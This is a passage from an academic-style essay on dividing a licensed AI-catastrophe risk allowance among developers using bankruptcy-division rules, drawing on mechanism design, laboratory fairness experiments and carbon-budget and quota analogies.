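The rules can survive this objection, because their mathematics needs only an agreed measure of how much each developer should count. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, distinguish absolute claims from notional ones. If Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60, each creditor has an absolute claim, and anything less than full payment wrongs him. If Anna and Beta have worked one and three days a week on a project now worth 20, each has only a notional claim to the 20. Anna should get part of it, and how much depends on how her work compares with Beta's. Developers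 could have notional claims of this kind once an authority has decided to license some risk and announced what will count.

An authority that relies on notional claims cannot use arguments from property law. Concede-and-divide, for example, gives B whatever part of the allowance A did not request. This makes sense between two creditors, because nobody else has a claim to the money. With risk, the authority could just as well leave that part unused, for the benefit of the public.

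### Leaving part of the allowance unused

Anna and Beta created the value of their project, so Wintein and Heilmann hold that together they have an absolute claim to all of it. Developers did not create the public's tolerance for risk, so it's hard to see why they would have a joint claim to use it up.

Broome goes further and denies that fairness ever requires handing out all of the good. Heilmann and Wintein illustrate this in *How to be fairer* (2015) with a failed bank that has 900 euros left and owes its customers 800, 400 and 200. On Broome's view, paying them 8, 4 and 2 euros is as fair as dividing all 900 proportionally. Several critics reject this, and for money they seem right, because the other 886 euros would help nobody. Broome's view is more attractive for risk, because awards of 16.7, 33.3 and 50 units to A, B and C are in the same proportions as awards of 33.3, 66.7 and 100,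 and they halve the chance of a catastrophe.

Without balance, however, the earlier theorems no longer narrow the choice of rule. A rule that gives everybody zero treats equals equally, is consistent, satisfies both composition axioms, ignores excessive requests and rewards neither merging nor splitting. The authority can avoid this problem by choosing a lower total before it sees any requests and requiring the awards to add up to it. All the theorems then apply to the lower total.

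If the unused amount depends on the requests, the authority can use it to deter lies. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, designed a partial allocation mechanism for dividing several goods without payments. It starts from the proportionally fair division, which maximises the product of everyone's benefits. It then repeats the calculation without each claimant i in turn, and lets i keep only the fraction

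fᵢ = (product of the others' benefits with i present) / (product of the others' benefits without i).

Suppose an authority has separate allowances of 100 units for cyberattack risk and 100 units for biological risk. A can use only cyber units, while B values both kinds equally. If A receives x cyber units and B receives everything else, the product of their benefits is x(200 − x), which is largest when x = 100. A is then due all the cyber units and B all the biological ones. A's presence halves B's benefit from 200 to 100, so A keeps half of its share, or 50 units. B's presence doesn't reduce A's benefit, so B keeps all 100 of its units.

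Suppose B falsely reports that a cyber unit is worth three biological units to it. The proportionally fair division would then give B 33.3 cyber units as well as the 100 biological ones. But B's presence would now cut A's benefit from 100 to 66.7, so B would keep only two thirds of its 133.3 units, or 88.9, which is less than the 100 it gets by telling the truth.

The same holds in general. When we multiply a claimant's true benefit by the fraction it keeps, the numerator becomes the product of everybody's benefits, which an honest report maximises, and the denominator doesn't depend on what the claimant reports.

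Cole and colleagues prove that the mechanism gives everyone at least 1/e, or about 37%, of their proportionally fair benefit, and that no truthful mechanism can guarantee everyone more than half. They regard the discarded goods as a kind of payment that benefits nobody. This main drawback becomes an advantage when the mechanism divides risk, because the 50 unused cyber units make the public safer.

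The mechanism is of little use when there is only one allowance to divide. Three developers sharing 200 units would each be due 66.7 but would keep only four ninths of that, or 29.6. This is the mechanism's worst case for three claimants, and equal division would be just as truthful. The proof also assumes that a developer's benefit grows in proportion to its award, so it doesn't cover a developer that needs only 40 units, or one whose project is worthless below some minimum.

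### More risk for the less careful developer

Unlike the size of a debt, the size of a request for risk may reflect how carefully the claimant behaves. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describe a three-way relationship between a system's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk that society tolerates, in which fixing any two determines the third. Two developers with equally capable systems will therefore request different amounts if one has weaker safeguards.

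Suppose X and Y plan identical systems. X's safeguards limit its risk to 100 units, so it requests 100. Y spends less on safety and requests 300. If 200 units are available, the proportional and Talmud rules both give X 50 and Y 150. Constrained equal losses (CEL) gives Y all 200. Only constrained equal awards (CEA) gives them 100 each. If Y copied X's safeguards, both would request 100 units and could run their systems in full, and the public would face no more risk than before.

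The problem comes from claims monotonicity, which guarantees that a developer that drops a safeguard and requests more never receives less. But the incentive also depends on what a developer can do with its award, and a safer developer can do more with each unit. Suppose twenty developers each request 20 units, 200 units are available, and each developer can scale its plans to fit its award. One then halves its risk, so it needs only 10 units for the same plans.

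| Rule | Award before and after | Share of its plans it can carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 → 5.1 | 50% → 51% |
| CEA | 10 → 10 | 50% → 100% |
| CEL | 10 → 0.5 | 50% → 5% |
| Talmud | 10 → 5 | 50% → 50% |

CEA lets the developer keep all the benefit of its safety work. Under the proportional rule, nearly all of the benefit goes to the other nineteen, and under CEL the developer would have to abandon most of its plans. This is a strong argument for CEA, but it applies only to developers that request more than the common level. A developer that already receives its full request gains no allowance by becoming safer.

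Research on investors supports this ranking. In studies that Thomson reviews, people decide how much to invest in a firm knowing how a bankruptcy would be settled. One of these studies found that, when two rules are mixed, total investment rises as weight shifts from CEA to the proportional rule, and also as it shifts from the proportional rule to CEL. If developers chose their level of danger as investors choose their stakes, CEL would encourage the most danger and CEA the least. The comparison is loose because investors risk their own money, while developers would be imposing risk on others.

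The authority could instead base shares on the public benefit of each project. Anna and Beta both have claims to the whole 20, but Beta's is three times as strong because she did three times the work. Similarly, X and Y could both have claims to the whole allowance, each as strong as the benefit of the project is large. X and Y promise the same benefit, so they would get 100 units each. If X promised three times as much benefit as Y, X would be due 150 units and Y 50. X needs only 100, so the authority could give the other 50 to Y or leave them unused. Benefit is hard to measure, though, because somebody would have to compare a new drug with a better coding assistant, and developers would have as much reason to exaggerate benefits as they now have to exaggerate needs.

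Another repair is to count only the risk that a system would carry with the best safeguards that auditors have found in use. Y's request of 300 would then count as 100, because X has shown that 100 is achievable. Izquierdo and Rafels (2024), in *An egalitarian approach for the adjudication of conflicting claims*, provide a formula that could do this less abruptly. Each claimant has a reference point aᵢ, and the rule equalises the differences between awards and reference points as far as possible:

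xᵢ = min(max(aᵢ + λ, 0), cᵢ).

Setting every reference point to zero gives CEA, and setting each one equal to the developer's request gives CEL. The source does not cover safety benchmarks, but suppose auditors decided that best practice would cut A's risk from 100 units to 80 and C's from 300 to 100, and that B already follows best practice at 200. With these benchmarks as reference points and 200 units to share, each developer would receive 60 units less than its benchmark, so A would get 20, B 140 and C 40. Under CEL, B would get 50 and C 150.

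A benchmark is only as reliable as the auditors' judgment of how one company's safeguards would work on another's system. It could also discourage invention, because a developer that found a better safeguard would lower everybody's benchmark, including its own. The authority could reduce this effect by fixing benchmarks for several years or by letting the inventor keep its old benchmark.

### How risks combine

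Adding up requests overstates the combined risk when the probabilities are large. Three independent risks of 10%, for example, come to 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. An authority that wanted exact addition could measure risk on a logarithmic scale:

r = −ln(1 − p).

On this scale, a probability of 10% becomes 0.105. Three such risks add up to 0.316, which converts back to 1 − e^(−0.316), or 27.1%. A ceiling of 30% becomes 0.357, and dividing it equally among three developers gives each 0.119, or a risk of 11.2%. The scale hardly matters for an allowance as small as ours, since 200 units become 200.02.

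Shared causes of failure are a much bigger problem. Suppose systems A and B each carry 100 units of risk, 80 of them from a flaw in a shared component that would cause a catastrophe through both at once. The total risk is then 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 units, although the two figures add up to 200. Closing A would remove only 20 units.

No division of the 120 units is satisfactory. If the authority split the shared part equally, counting 60 units against each of A and B, and A then closed, B would be responsible for all 100 units of its risk and would exceed its award without having changed anything. Population monotonicity guarantees that B's award does not fall when A leaves and frees its units, but it assumes that B's request stays the same, whereas here the amount B is responsible for depends on who else is operating.

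Risks can also combine to exceed their sum. One developer's system might be good at finding software vulnerabilities and another's at running thousands of agents that could exploit them. Each might carry 10 units of risk alone, while the two together carry 100. The extra 80 units come from the combination, so a new system could make an already licensed one more dangerous.

A smaller version of this problem arises in *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), which divides one AI system's risk among its datasets, hardware and models. *CENTRY* adds up the three parts without claiming that they are independent, and its rating procedure assigns any interactions to one part or another. That is reasonable for diagnosing a fault within one system. Among competing companies, though, whoever designed the procedure would be deciding which companies the interactions count against.

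They also define risk as expected harm, which partly avoids the problem. If A's and B's systems would each kill 1,000 people if it failed, their expected deaths add up exactly, even if both would fail together. But the sum counts people twice if both failures would kill the same people, and it doesn't settle who is responsible for harm that takes two systems to cause.

Perhaps the most practical solution is for the authority to reserve 80 of its 200 units for the shared component and divide the other 120 among developers for the risks each creates alone. Replacing the component would free the 80 units for all developers. But any one developer would receive only some of them, so the authority might have to charge all the component's users for its replacement.

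### Requests that are ranges

Even an honest developer may not know how much risk it will need to impose. *On Bankruptcy Game Theoretic Interval Rules* (2013) studies claims expressed as ranges, such as 80 to 150. It extends a standard theorem to such claims when the estate is certain, and uses counterexamples to show that the extension does not easily carry over when the estate is uncertain too. An authority that fixes its allowance in advance would at least have the easier case, where only the claims are uncertain.

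A range alone leaves out how likely each value is. Xue (2017), in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs*, uses probabilities instead, and assumes that the resource must be divided before anyone learns its true need. In her example there are 48 units and three claimants, each of whom needs 50 on average:

- claimant 1 needs exactly 50;
- claimant 2 needs 50 with a probability of 98%, and 0 or 100 with a probability of 1% each;
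- claimant 3 needs either 0 or 100, with equal probability.

Giving all 48 units to claimant 1 avoids waste, but it gives claimant 2 nothing because of a tiny uncertainty. Dividing in proportion to average needs gives each claimant 16 and ignores the uncertainty. One of Xue's rules makes the sum of award and expected waste equal for all claimants. Claimant 3 wastes its award half of the time, so each unit it receives counts as 1.5, and claimants 1, 2 and 3 receive about 18.1, 17.9 and 12.0.

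The rules in *Equal-quantile rules in resource allocation with uncertain needs* (Long, Sethuraman and Xue, 2021) give every claimant the same probability of receiving enough, up to a maximum λ, and can leave part of the resource unallocated. Suppose developers A, B and C each need 100 units on average. A's need is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 110, B's between 50 and 150, and C's between 0 and 200. With 200 units to share, the awards are 93.8, 68.8 and 37.5, and each developer has about a 19% chance of receiving enough.

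With 400 units and λ = 0.75, the awards are 105, 125 and 150, and the authority keeps the last 20 units. The least certain developer gets the least from a small allowance and the most from a large one. In an earlier presentation, Long and colleagues derive λ from how bad waste and shortage each are. A value of 0.75 is right if each missing unit is three times as bad as each wasted one.

Risk that is awarded to a developer but never used harms nobody. But a developer with 20 spare units could relax its safeguards until it had used them, which is still a reason to withhold them. Developers could also misstate their ranges. With 200 units to share, C could raise its award from 37.5 to 54.5 by claiming that it needed between 50 and 150. Xue assumes that the probabilities are objectively verifiable, an even stronger assumption than those in the audit models.

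A division that looks fair in advance may look unfair later if, for example, C turns out to need nothing and B needs 150. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) examines this conflict for goods of uncertain value, such as fishing grounds where fishers expect equal catches but may not get them. If the authority could reallocate units during the year, it could correct some of these results, but developers might then have less reason to forecast carefully.

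A system's danger is uncertain, as is the amount its developer needs. For a single year, the authority can reduce the uncertainty about danger to one number by taking an average. A system that probably carries 10 units of risk, but has a 1% chance of carrying 10,000, has an average risk of about 110. Requests should therefore use the average rather than the most likely value. However, this makes requests for poorly understood systems large, so under most of the rules a developer could gain from ignorance just as it could from weak safeguards.

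### Awards too small to use

Money is useful in any amount, but a developer may be unable to do anything with half the risk that its project requires. Suppose A, B and C each plan one system, with risks of 100, 200 and 300 units respectively, and cannot scale it down. With 200 units to share, all four rules give every developer less than it needs, so the authority would hand out the whole allowance and no project could proceed.

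The authority can license either A or B, but not both, and C's project is too risky to license. A lottery could choose between A and B. If A wins with a probability of two thirds and B with one third, each has an expected award of 66.7 units, the same as under CEA. When A wins, 100 units stay unused because no other project fits, so the authority cannot satisfy balance.

If every developer could work with a smaller minimum, the two-step scheme of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues would help. With a baseline of 60 units, the awards would be 61.9, 66.7 and 71.4. With a baseline of 80, the three developers would need 240 units, so the authority would have to exclude one.

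Research on indivisible goods mostly concerns a milder problem, in which awards must be whole units but every unit is useful. Thomson notes that even equal treatment of equals is impossible when two identical claimants share an odd number of units. The most one can require is that their awards differ by no more than one unit.

Wintein recommends the methods that parliaments use to turn votes into seats, which need no lottery. Suppose the authority divides its 200 units into five blocks of 40. One such method divides each request by 1, 3, 5 and so on, and awards one block for each of the five largest results. These are 300, 200, 100, 100 and 66.7, so A receives one block, and B and C receive two each. The method stays close to proportional division, but the choice of divisors can determine who gets the last block.

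Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2021), in *Compensation and sacrifice in the probabilistic rationing of indivisible units*, prefer lotteries. In their example, claimants request 2, 30 and 50 units, but only 10 are available. Conditional full compensation, the axiom Yeh used to single out CEA, guarantees the first claimant its 2 units. The opposite principle gives priority to those with the most at stake, so the claimant that requested 50 receives all 10.

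They also find that a compromise is harder to reach with whole units than with divisible ones. When units are divisible, the Talmud rule is consistent and applies the 1/n guarantee to losses as well as awards. With whole units, no lottery both meets the corresponding conditions and gives two claimants an even chance at a disputed last unit. An authority that preferred the Talmud rule would have to give up one of these properties.

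Martínez and Moreno-Ternero mention rotation as another way to share what cannot be split, as divorced parents do with custody. A and B could run their systems in alternate years, but this would work only if the risk from a system ended when its developer stopped running it. If someone stole a copy of A's system during A's year, the risk from that system would continue through B's year.

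## What surveys, experiments and real quotas show

An authority would need developers, governments and the public to accept its rule for dividing the allowance. Over the past two decades, economists have asked students which division of money they consider fair, and have also had them bargain over money for themselves. People with nothing at stake mostly choose proportional division, though fewer do so when the claims look like needs. People who bargain in pairs for themselves agree on shares that are much closer to equal.

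### Judges with nothing to gain

For *Fairness in bankruptcy situations* (2015), Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues created bankruptcies in a laboratory. In each of 31 short rounds, 109 students at the Norwegian School of Economics chose one of five imaginary firms to work for and did a task such as counting squares or adding numbers. Each time they met the target, they earned a claim of 15 kroner on that firm. For every student, three of the five firms then failed, with only enough money to pay 35%, 50% or 65% of the claims. Other students, who had no stake in the case, divided that money between pairs of claimants.

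The researchers estimate from 426 such decisions that 85.4% of the arbitrators favoured the proportional rule, 11.5% constrained equal losses (CEL) and 3.1% constrained equal awards (CEA). They found no sign that anyone followed the Talmud rule.

The decisions were messier than these percentages suggest. In 14.8% of them, an arbitrator gave someone more than they had claimed or gave the smaller claimant more than the larger one. The statistical model assumes that each person believes in one of the three rules and treats any departure from it as noise. More than half of the students also said they knew something about bankruptcy law, which normally divides money proportionally among unsecured creditors, so some may have repeated the law instead of judging its fairness.

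Like the arbitrators, officials dividing a risk allowance would have no stake in the result, but they would know much less about the claims. The arbitrators could trust the claims because a computer had recorded the work behind each one. They also had to hand out all the money, so we don't know whether they would have held some back if every krone had endangered a third party.

A written survey gave a similar result. In *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2006) asked 59 first-year students in Vienna to imagine two partners who had always split a budget of 2,490 according to performance. The budget had dropped to 2,050, and the students had to say how a neutral arbitrator should divide it. Some read that the partners had previously received 1,640 and 850, and others read 1,980 and 510.

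With the first pair of claims, the students gave the better performer 65.2% on average, very close to the proportional share of 65.9%. With the more unequal pair they gave 75.4%, below the proportional share of 79.5% and almost the same as the CEA share of 75.1%. The match with CEA is partly a coincidence of averaging different answers. Of the 29 students who judged the more unequal claims, 14 were closest to the proportional rule, seven to CEA, and four each to CEL and a plain equal split.

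The Talmud rule gives the same awards as CEL in both of these problems, because the budget is larger than either claim. A student who chose those awards could have had either rule in mind.

About 60 more students then ranked four rules after reading a description of each. The proportional rule came first for 46, the equal-losses rule for nine, the equal-awards rule for three and an equal split for two. The wording probably helped the proportional rule, since it told students that the partners had always divided the money by performance and that performance could be measured objectively. A developer's forecast of its own needs is not an objective measure, and there is no custom of dividing a risk allowance by such forecasts.

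### Bargaining over their own money

Gächter and Riedl put 80 other students in the partners' position with real money. A general knowledge quiz decided who in each pair had the higher claim. The students then rolled dice, which usually meant they had to bargain over the smaller budget instead of receiving their claims. They had 15 minutes to agree by computer, and if they failed, neither received any of the budget.

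The table compares their agreements with the three rules and with the judgements of the students with no stake, by the share of the budget that went to the person with the higher claim.

| | Claims of 1,640 and 850 | Claims of 1,980 and 510 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 50% |
| CEA | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| Proportional | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| CEL | 69.3% | 85.9% |
| Average judgement without a stake | 65.2% | 75.4% |
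| Average agreement | 57.3% | 58.5% |

With the more unequal claims, the average agreement gave about 850 points to the person who had claimed only 510. O'Neill's model does not allow anyone to receive more than they claim. Claims still had some influence, since all the agreements in a control group without claims were equal splits.

Gächter and Riedl conclude that the equal-awards rule describes the agreements best. For the more unequal claims, their conclusion depends on the rule's narrow lead in average ranking. Fifteen of the 22 pairs that reached agreement were closer to an equal split than to any of the three rules.

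Both students in a pair would lose everything if they failed to agree, as nine of the 40 pairs did, so in that respect they had equal bargaining power. States negotiating over a risk allowance would not, because if the talks collapsed, the leading AI powers would probably keep building, while a state with few projects would have little to continue. The experiment therefore probably overstates how equally a treaty would divide the allowance.

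### Choosing a rule by vote

The procedure can matter more than anyone's sense of fairness. In *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims* (Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti, 2009), 300 students in Alicante played in groups of three to divide 20 among claims of 49, 46 and 5. In every game, each player named the equal-awards, proportional or equal-losses rule.

In one game, if the players named different rules, the computer cut each claim to the largest award that any of those rules would give it, then repeated the process with the reduced claims. Suppose A, B and C are dividing the allowance of 200 units, and A names CEA, B the proportional rule and C CEL. The first round cuts the requests to 66.7 units for A, 66.7 for B and 150 for C. The second cuts C's request to 122.2 and leaves the other two unchanged. With further rounds C's request approaches 66.7, so a single vote for CEA is enough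 to produce the CEA division.

Two other games favoured the proportional rule and CEL, respectively, in the same way. In each of the three games, players ended up with the favoured rule in at least 96% of rounds. An authority that let developers negotiate under such a procedure would in effect be choosing the rule for them.

The fourth game favoured no rule. Players received an award only if the rule they named won the most votes in their group, and otherwise they paid a small fine. When the researchers described the problem as a bankruptcy, whole groups agreed on the proportional rule in 55% of the first ten rounds and 89% of the last ten. Among students who saw only a table of payoffs, the figures were 28% and 66%. Groups agreed on the equal-awards or equal-losses rule in no more than 4% of rounds at any stage.

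The bankruptcy story clearly helped the proportional rule, which suggests that many students regarded proportional division as the normal solution. But the rule also had a tactical advantage, because it gave the player with the middle claim 9.2, compared with 7.5 under equal awards and 8.5 under equal losses, and was the second choice of both other players. Herrero and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the result.

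If our three developers could vote for the Talmud rule, it would have the tactical advantage, because a majority prefers it to each of the other rules. In the students' problem, the Talmud rule would have given the middle player only 8.75, so the proportional rule would have kept its advantage even if the Talmud rule had been a fourth option. The experiment is better evidence that people can agree on a compromise than that they will always choose the same one.

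### How much the story matters

Herrero and colleagues also gave a questionnaire to 164 students who had not played the games. It used the same numbers as the games, but the students judged as outsiders and read six different stories about where the claims came from.

| Who has the claims | CEA | Proportional | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors of a failed bank | 6% | 89% | 5% |
| Shareholders of a failed bank | 6% | 68% | 26% |
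| Charities that a failed bank had agreed to support | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| Creditors of a dead person's estate | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Sons whose father had promised each a sum | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| Taxpayers who must raise a fixed sum | 11% | 56% | 33% |

The proportional rule was the most popular in every story, but its support ranged from 46% to 89%, and only 16% of the students chose it all six times. Only 6% chose the equal-awards rule in the story about depositors, although the researchers had expected it to be popular there because small depositors often have priority in practice.

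A developer's request is probably most like a charity's claim, because the bank had promised more to charities with greater social value. In that story CEL came within four percentage points of the proportional rule. Herrero and colleagues see a similar pattern in an earlier health care study, where respondents slightly preferred CEL, and suggest that people favor the rule when claims reflect needs. Developers with large plans would therefore have good reason to describe their requests as needs. That would be a problem for the authority, because developers can gain most by exaggerating under CEL.

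The largest of these surveys, *Equality preference in the claims problem* (Bosmans and Schokkaert, 2009), tested whether people stick to one rule as the numbers change. It presented nine problems to 548 economics and business students in Belgium and Germany. About half the students read about the owners of a firm that could not pay their agreed salaries, and the others read about pensioners whom the government could not pay in full.

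In three of the problems, the claims were 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 euros, ten times the requests of A, B and C. When there were 1,500 euros to share, 70% of respondents chose proportional division for the firm and 55% for the pensions. Only 11% wanted a more equal division among the owners, compared with 29% among the pensioners.

Proportional division was especially popular with these claims, perhaps because it was easy to calculate, so our own example may make the rule look more attractive than less convenient figures would. When claims of 500, 2,000 and 3,500 euros had to be met from 4,500 euros, only 31% chose proportional division for the pensions, while 47% chose a more equal division.

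The proportional rule was followed in all nine problems by 36% of those who read about the firm and 19% of those who read about pensions. No other rule was consistently followed by more than 2%. Most people therefore didn't consistently follow any rule economists have proposed, although the proportional rule came closest to the answers of 71% in the firm story and 56% in the pensions story.

Respondents were reluctant to leave anyone with nothing, which the equal-losses rule often does. They also disliked giving equal awards to people with different claims, which the equal-awards rule does. Many chose more equal divisions as the amount to share shrank. The Talmud rule's divisions also become more equal, but virtually nobody followed that rule throughout.

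Bosmans and Schokkaert think the pensions story made people more egalitarian because they wanted every pensioner to have enough to live on, a reason several respondents gave in their comments. The equivalent for developers might be a minimum award large enough to run some useful system. But the public might care much less about this minimum, because a developer with too little allowance may only have to delay a product, while a pensioner with too little money suffers hardship.

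These participants were all students at European universities, and they divided money that the claimants had earned, saved or been promised. They favored proportional division when they had no reason to doubt the claims, and might well have trusted it less if they had known that claimants could claim any amount.

### Countries and the carbon budget

A carbon budget is closer to a risk allowance than the money divided in surveys is, because every country's emissions add to a danger that all countries share, while a claimant who spends money from a survey harms nobody. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues treat the world's remaining carbon budget as a bankrupt estate, an idea from a 2016 paper by Giménez-Gómez and co-authors. The estate is the amount of carbon that countries can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit, such as 2°C, and each country's claim is its projected emissions.

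They suggest basing those claims on the pledges countries made under the Paris Agreement. Governments write the pledges themselves, much as developers would write their own requests. A country that promises deep cuts lowers its own claim, so under the proportional rule it would receive less than a similar country that promised little. CEA would give both countries the same amount as long as both claimed more than the common level.

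Countries would disagree over which rule to use, as developers do. Countries with low projected emissions should prefer the equal-awards rule (CEA), which favours small claimants, and heavy emitters should prefer the equal-losses rule (CEL).

The division under CEA also depends heavily on who counts as a claimant. A country of a billion people and a country of ten million would get the same amount if both projected emissions above the common level. Governments would probably reject that and ask for shares per person. A treaty on AI risk would face a similar dispute over whether to count states, companies or the people who stand to benefit.

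Bandyopadhyay and colleagues recommend a two-step compromise that gives everyone a fixed baseline, then divides the rest in proportion to the unmet claims. They derive it from two axioms. The first is that every claimant receives at least the baseline, or its full claim if that is smaller. The second is that claimants whose claims exceed the baseline cannot raise their joint award by moving claims among themselves.

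For example, with a baseline of 40 units, B receives 66.7 units and C receives 83.3. If B transferred a project with a risk of 50 units to C, B would receive 58.3 and C 91.7, and their total would still be 150. But the axiom does not prevent C from creating new claimants. If C applied through three subsidiaries that requested 100 units each, the five claimants' baselines of 40 would use up the whole allowance, and C would collect 120 units instead of 83.3.

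An older version of this compromise is even easier to manipulate. Giménez-Gómez and Peris proposed in 2014 that the baseline should equal the smallest claim, if there is enough to give everyone that much. With an allowance of 400 units, A, B and C would each start with 100, and their final awards would be 100, 133.3 and 166.7. If C moved one unit of its request to a subsidiary, the baseline would fall from 100 to 1, and C and its subsidiary would receive 200 between them. The older rule is also inconsistent, because if A left with its 100 units, B and C would share the remaining 300 equally, and B's award would rise from 133.3 to 150. A baseline that the authority fixes in advance avoids both problems.

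The newer compromise might also appeal to rival companies because the authority could publish the totals and keep each developer's plans confidential. Once the requests below the baseline are known, a developer can calculate its award from its own request, the total of all requests, the number of developers and the allowance. With only two developers, though, either could find the other's request by subtracting its own from the total.

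The same method can divide losses instead of awards. In our example, each developer would first give up 40 of the units it requested, and the authority would divide the remaining shortfall of 280 units in proportion to what was left of their requests. The awards would be 25, 66.7 and 108.3, between those of the proportional rule and CEL.

The comparison with carbon is limited because governments can estimate emissions from fuel use and correct a country's account if it exceeds its share, but no comparable measurement exists for a small probability of catastrophe. An authority might therefore never learn that a developer had used three times its award.

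### Quotas based on past production

Some existing quota systems combine a minimum with proportional shares. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues report that fishing and dairy quotas often give each producer enough to survive on and then divide the rest according to capacity or past production. Food rationing often gives everyone a basic amount and divides further supplies in proportion to need or population.

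These examples show that officials can administer a two-step rule. They are weaker evidence that the rule is fair, because producers may accept a quota for other reasons, such as having no alternative. The quotas also avoid much of the problem of exaggerated requests, because officials can check last year's milk deliveries more easily than next year's plans.

An authority for AI could imitate the quotas by basing requests on past activity, such as the computing power each developer used last year. That would favour established companies and leave newcomers with little more than the minimum. It would also give developers a reason to expand as fast as possible before the scheme began. To prevent this, the authority would have to use records from before it announced the scheme, but AI changes so quickly that they would soon be out of date.
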